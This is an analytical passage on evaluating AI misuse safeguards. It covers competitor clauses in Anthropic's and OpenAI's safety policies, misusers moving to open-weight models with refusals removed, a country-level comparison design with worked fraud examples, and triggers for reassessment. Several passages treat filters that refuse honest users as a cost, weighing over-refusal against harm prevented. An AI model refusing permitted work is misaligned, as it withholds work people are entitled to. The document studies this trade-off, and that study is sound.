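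Even if a rival has no protections, Anthropic promises in its policy to maintain or improve its current safeguards against help with known chemical and biological weapons. It can consider rivals when deciding whether to keep building and releasing models. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic justifies continuing partly because others pose the same risk, it must explain how its models and protections compare with theirs, what benefits continuing brings, and what it has done to promote regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint board members, must both approve the decision. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a large risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk others already pose.

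An appendix also commits Anthropic to do more if its rivals do. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show it has contained the catastrophic risks, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, and delay its own models until it can. "Highly capable" means roughly able to take over AI research, so the promise does not cover the everyday misuse that most safeguards are for.

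### For and against such clauses

The formula supports the clauses because when $d \cdot s$ is close to 1, a safeguard on one model prevents almost nothing but still burdens honest users. Anthropic adds that if careful companies stop while others go ahead, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. It is also better to announce an adjustment, as OpenAI promises to do, than to make it quietly.

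The first objection to relaxing a safeguard is that the company that would save money and win customers by doing so also judges whether the rival's model is comparable and whether the change matters. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause as soon as the company published it. Anthropic's retreat from its earlier commitment drew a harsher response. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argued that the retreat broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the goals Anthropic now publishes for its own safety work are not hard commitments.

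Companies might all cite one another to justify weakening their safeguards. OpenAI's third condition partly prevents this. Suppose companies A, B and C block 90, 80 and 30 percent of dangerous requests. A and B may both cite C and drop to just above 30 percent, but C can't cite anyone, because nobody is less protective. Two companies therefore can't reduce their safeguards to nothing by citing each other, but they can follow a third one down, and then follow any newcomer that blocks less than C.

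Open-weight models make the condition easy to meet, because someone has usually published a copy with the refusals removed, and almost any safeguard is more protective than that. The decision then depends on OpenAI's first condition, that overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise, which is a claim about $d$ and $s$. A company that relies on this first condition should publish both numbers for each group of misusers, limit the change to one kind of harm, and set a date when the old safeguard returns unless the evidence still supports the change. It should keep monitoring accounts in any case, since the rival's model has no such monitoring.

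The clauses also assume that a company can only react to what its rivals do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that companies copy one another's good practices, partly to compete for staff. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in it. If he is right, a company that relaxes a safeguard also weakens the pressure on everyone else, and $d$ will be higher next year than today's substitutes suggest. His claim deserves somewhat less weight because he is a chief executive describing his own company's influence. Z.ai's decision to let security partners use GLM-5.3 before anyone else, four months after Anthropic did the same with Mythos Preview, supports the claim a little, though Z.ai may have had other reasons.

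A better test began on November 30, when Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). If rivals take its customers, the case for clauses like these gets stronger.

### Comparing places before and after

Whatever the choice, someone should check whether harm fell. An evaluator can adapt Alpert and colleagues' comparison of states by their earlier misuse. For an AI safeguard, let $H_{gt}$ be the harm from all tools per 100,000 people in country $g$ and period $t$, and estimate

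$$H_{gt} = \alpha_g + \gamma_t + \delta_t \times \text{Reliance}_g + \varepsilon_{gt}$$

$\text{Reliance}_g$ is how much people in that country misused the protected model before the change, for example the number of requests the developer flagged per 100,000 people. The model's general popularity is not an adequate substitute, because in the opioid data earlier misuse of OxyContin predicted heroin deaths while misuse of painkillers in general did not. If $\delta_t$ is near zero before the change and negative afterwards, the safeguard reduced total harm. If it stays near zero, either misuse moved to other models or the safeguard stopped little misuse, and checking the developer's logs can help determine which. A positive value after the change would mean the substitutes did more harm than the safeguard prevented.

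Here is an invented example with two countries.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged requests per 100,000 people, before | 40 | 10 |
| Fraud reports per 100,000, year before | 200 | 150 |
| Fraud reports per 100,000, year after | 250 | 215 |
| Change | +50 | +65 |

The safeguard reduced fraud in country A, though a newspaper there might well call it a failure because fraud still rose by a quarter. Reports rose by 15 fewer per 100,000 people than in country B, which had 30 fewer flagged requests per 100,000 before the change. Dividing −15 by 30 gives a $\delta$ of −0.5, so the safeguard prevented about 20 reports per 100,000 in country A and 5 in country B. Without it, reports would have risen by 70 per 100,000 in both.

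This assumes that, without the safeguard, fraud reports would have grown by the same number in every country. If they would have grown by the same percentage, the safeguard prevented about 55 reports in country A instead of 20. The evaluator can check which assumption fits earlier years. Two countries may also differ for many other reasons, so a real study would need dozens of countries.

A developer of a closed model can introduce a safeguard in different countries on randomly chosen dates, which Purdue didn't do with its reformulation. That would give a cleaner comparison than any opioid study had. Some countries would go without the safeguard for a few extra weeks, which is hard to defend for the worst harms but reasonable for a new filter that might not work.

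Offenders and victims often live in different countries, which would make the results of a study of AI fraud less clear, as it did in the study of booter adverts. Sexual images of classmates are easier to study, because the person who makes them usually lives near the victim. For scams, comparing languages may work better than comparing countries.

The countries that relied most on the protected model may also be the quickest to adopt open-weight models, which would make the safeguard look worse than it was. A useful check is to run the same analysis on a harm the safeguard doesn't affect. If that harm also rose faster in the high-reliance countries, something other than the safeguard is contributing to the difference.

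The design doesn't work for biological weapons, because attacks are too rare to count.

### What to count

The study needs a measure of harm that doesn't depend on which model the offender used, and evidence of where the displaced misusers went.

| Indicator | What it can reveal | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by victims to police, banks and helplines | Harm from all tools | Many victims stay silent, and news coverage brings more of them forward |
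| Forum talk and prices | Which tools people recommend, and how hard access has become | Professionals keep quiet and sellers lie |
| Traces of AI models in seized tools | Which models offenders moved to | Offline models leave fewer traces |
| Altered models on public sites | How easy unguarded models are to get | Many people use them lawfully |
| Abuse of other companies' services | Switching between closed models | Companies have to share their records |

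The last two are close to what *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.ai, November 2026) recommends to developers who can't see how people use a model they have released. It also suggests shared systems for early warnings and incident reports, but acknowledges that these signals don't fully make up for what developers can't see.

Missing records can reverse a finding. Suppose police examine 100 seized hacking tools for traces of the AI model used to make them, such as an account key. They can recognize 90 percent of the tools made with the protected closed model but only 40 percent of those made with open-weight models. If they find traces of the closed model in 30 tools and of an open-weight model in 20, the true numbers are about 33 and 50. The uncorrected counts would wrongly suggest that most criminals stayed with the closed model. An evaluator can estimate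 the two detection rates by building some tools with each kind of model and giving them to the investigators unlabelled.

Changes in reporting cause a similar problem. If a safeguard arrives during a scandal, as X's limits on Grok did, victims learn that they can complain, so reports rise while harm falls. Surveying a random sample of people about whether they have been victims is slower and more expensive than counting complaints, but publicity affects the results less.

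### Three mistakes

The number of refusals is a poor measure of whether a safeguard reduces harm. Refusals go up when more people try to misuse a model, when the filter blocks more honest users, and when one person tries ten wordings of the same request.

A safeguard can reduce harm even if most of the misusers it blocks switch to an unguarded model. Journalists can always find someone who switched, so individual cases don't show that the safeguard failed. If 70 percent of blocked misusers switch and do 60 percent as much harm with the new model, the safeguard still prevents 58 percent of the harm.

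Measuring too soon can make a safeguard look better or worse than it is. A study of Mythos Preview's restrictions that ended after 90 days would have found no open-weight substitute, because GLM-5.3 arrived nearly two months later. The estimated harm from the OxyContin reformulation also kept growing for years. Early results can also understate a safeguard's benefits, because flaws take time to repair and people who never start misusing a tool don't show up in the first few months. An evaluator should publish an early figure if a decision depends on it, but date it and repeat the measurement after a year.

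All three are easier to avoid if the evaluator writes down in advance which harm to count, which groups to compare, when to measure, and what result would change the decision. Medical researchers do this before a trial, and the paper on threat actors recommends doing the same for assumptions about who the attackers are. Otherwise, a company that has already spent money on a safeguard can usually find some indicator that improved.

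### When to look again

The Concordia and Z.ai framework calls for developers to repeat the affected safety tests after any material change to a model's training data, later training, architecture, tool use or form of release. It also calls for periodic reviews of whether many small increases in capability have together changed what is safe to release. These are sensible triggers for reassessing the danger of the model itself, but the framework doesn't define how large a change must be to count as material. Z.ai also has an interest in the framework, because it makes GLM-5.3, whose staged release the framework uses as an example of good practice.

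Most changes in $d$ and $s$ come from outside the company, so an evaluator of a closed model's safeguard needs some further triggers:

- an open-weight model comes close to the protected model on the test nearest to the harm
- someone publishes an easy-to-install unguarded version, or a guide that novices can follow
- a rival tightens or relaxes its own safeguards
- police or a security firm trace a serious crime to a substitute
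- the targets' defenses change, for example because a new law makes banks refund victims
- six months pass without any of these

The evaluator can use the break-even point to judge how much a trigger matters. In the fraud example, the filter stopped being worthwhile when $d \cdot s$ reached 0.78. Suppose $d \cdot s$ is now 0.5, and the best substitute is 60 percent as effective as the protected model. If a new open-weight model is 95 percent as effective and the same share of people switch, $d \cdot s$ rises to 0.79, and the evaluator should remove the filter or at least make it refuse fewer honest users. If the new model is only 70 percent as effective, $d \cdot s$ rises to 0.58, and the evaluator can record the change and keep the filter as it is.

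The trigger about defenses reflects the framework's idea that the same model can be acceptable in one society and too dangerous in another, depending on how well each can withstand the harm. A country whose hospitals install updates within days can tolerate a stronger hacking model than one whose hospitals take a year. A global company would find it hard to run a different safeguard for every country, and misusers would route their requests through the country with the weakest one. The company can still use the differences in countries' defenses to decide where to focus its effort.

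Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release. If its developer later finds that it is too dangerous, the framework leaves the work of limiting misuse to hosting sites and defenders. The developer should immediately warn every company whose safeguards depended on the model being weak or hard to misuse, because those companies need to re-estimate how well their safeguards work.
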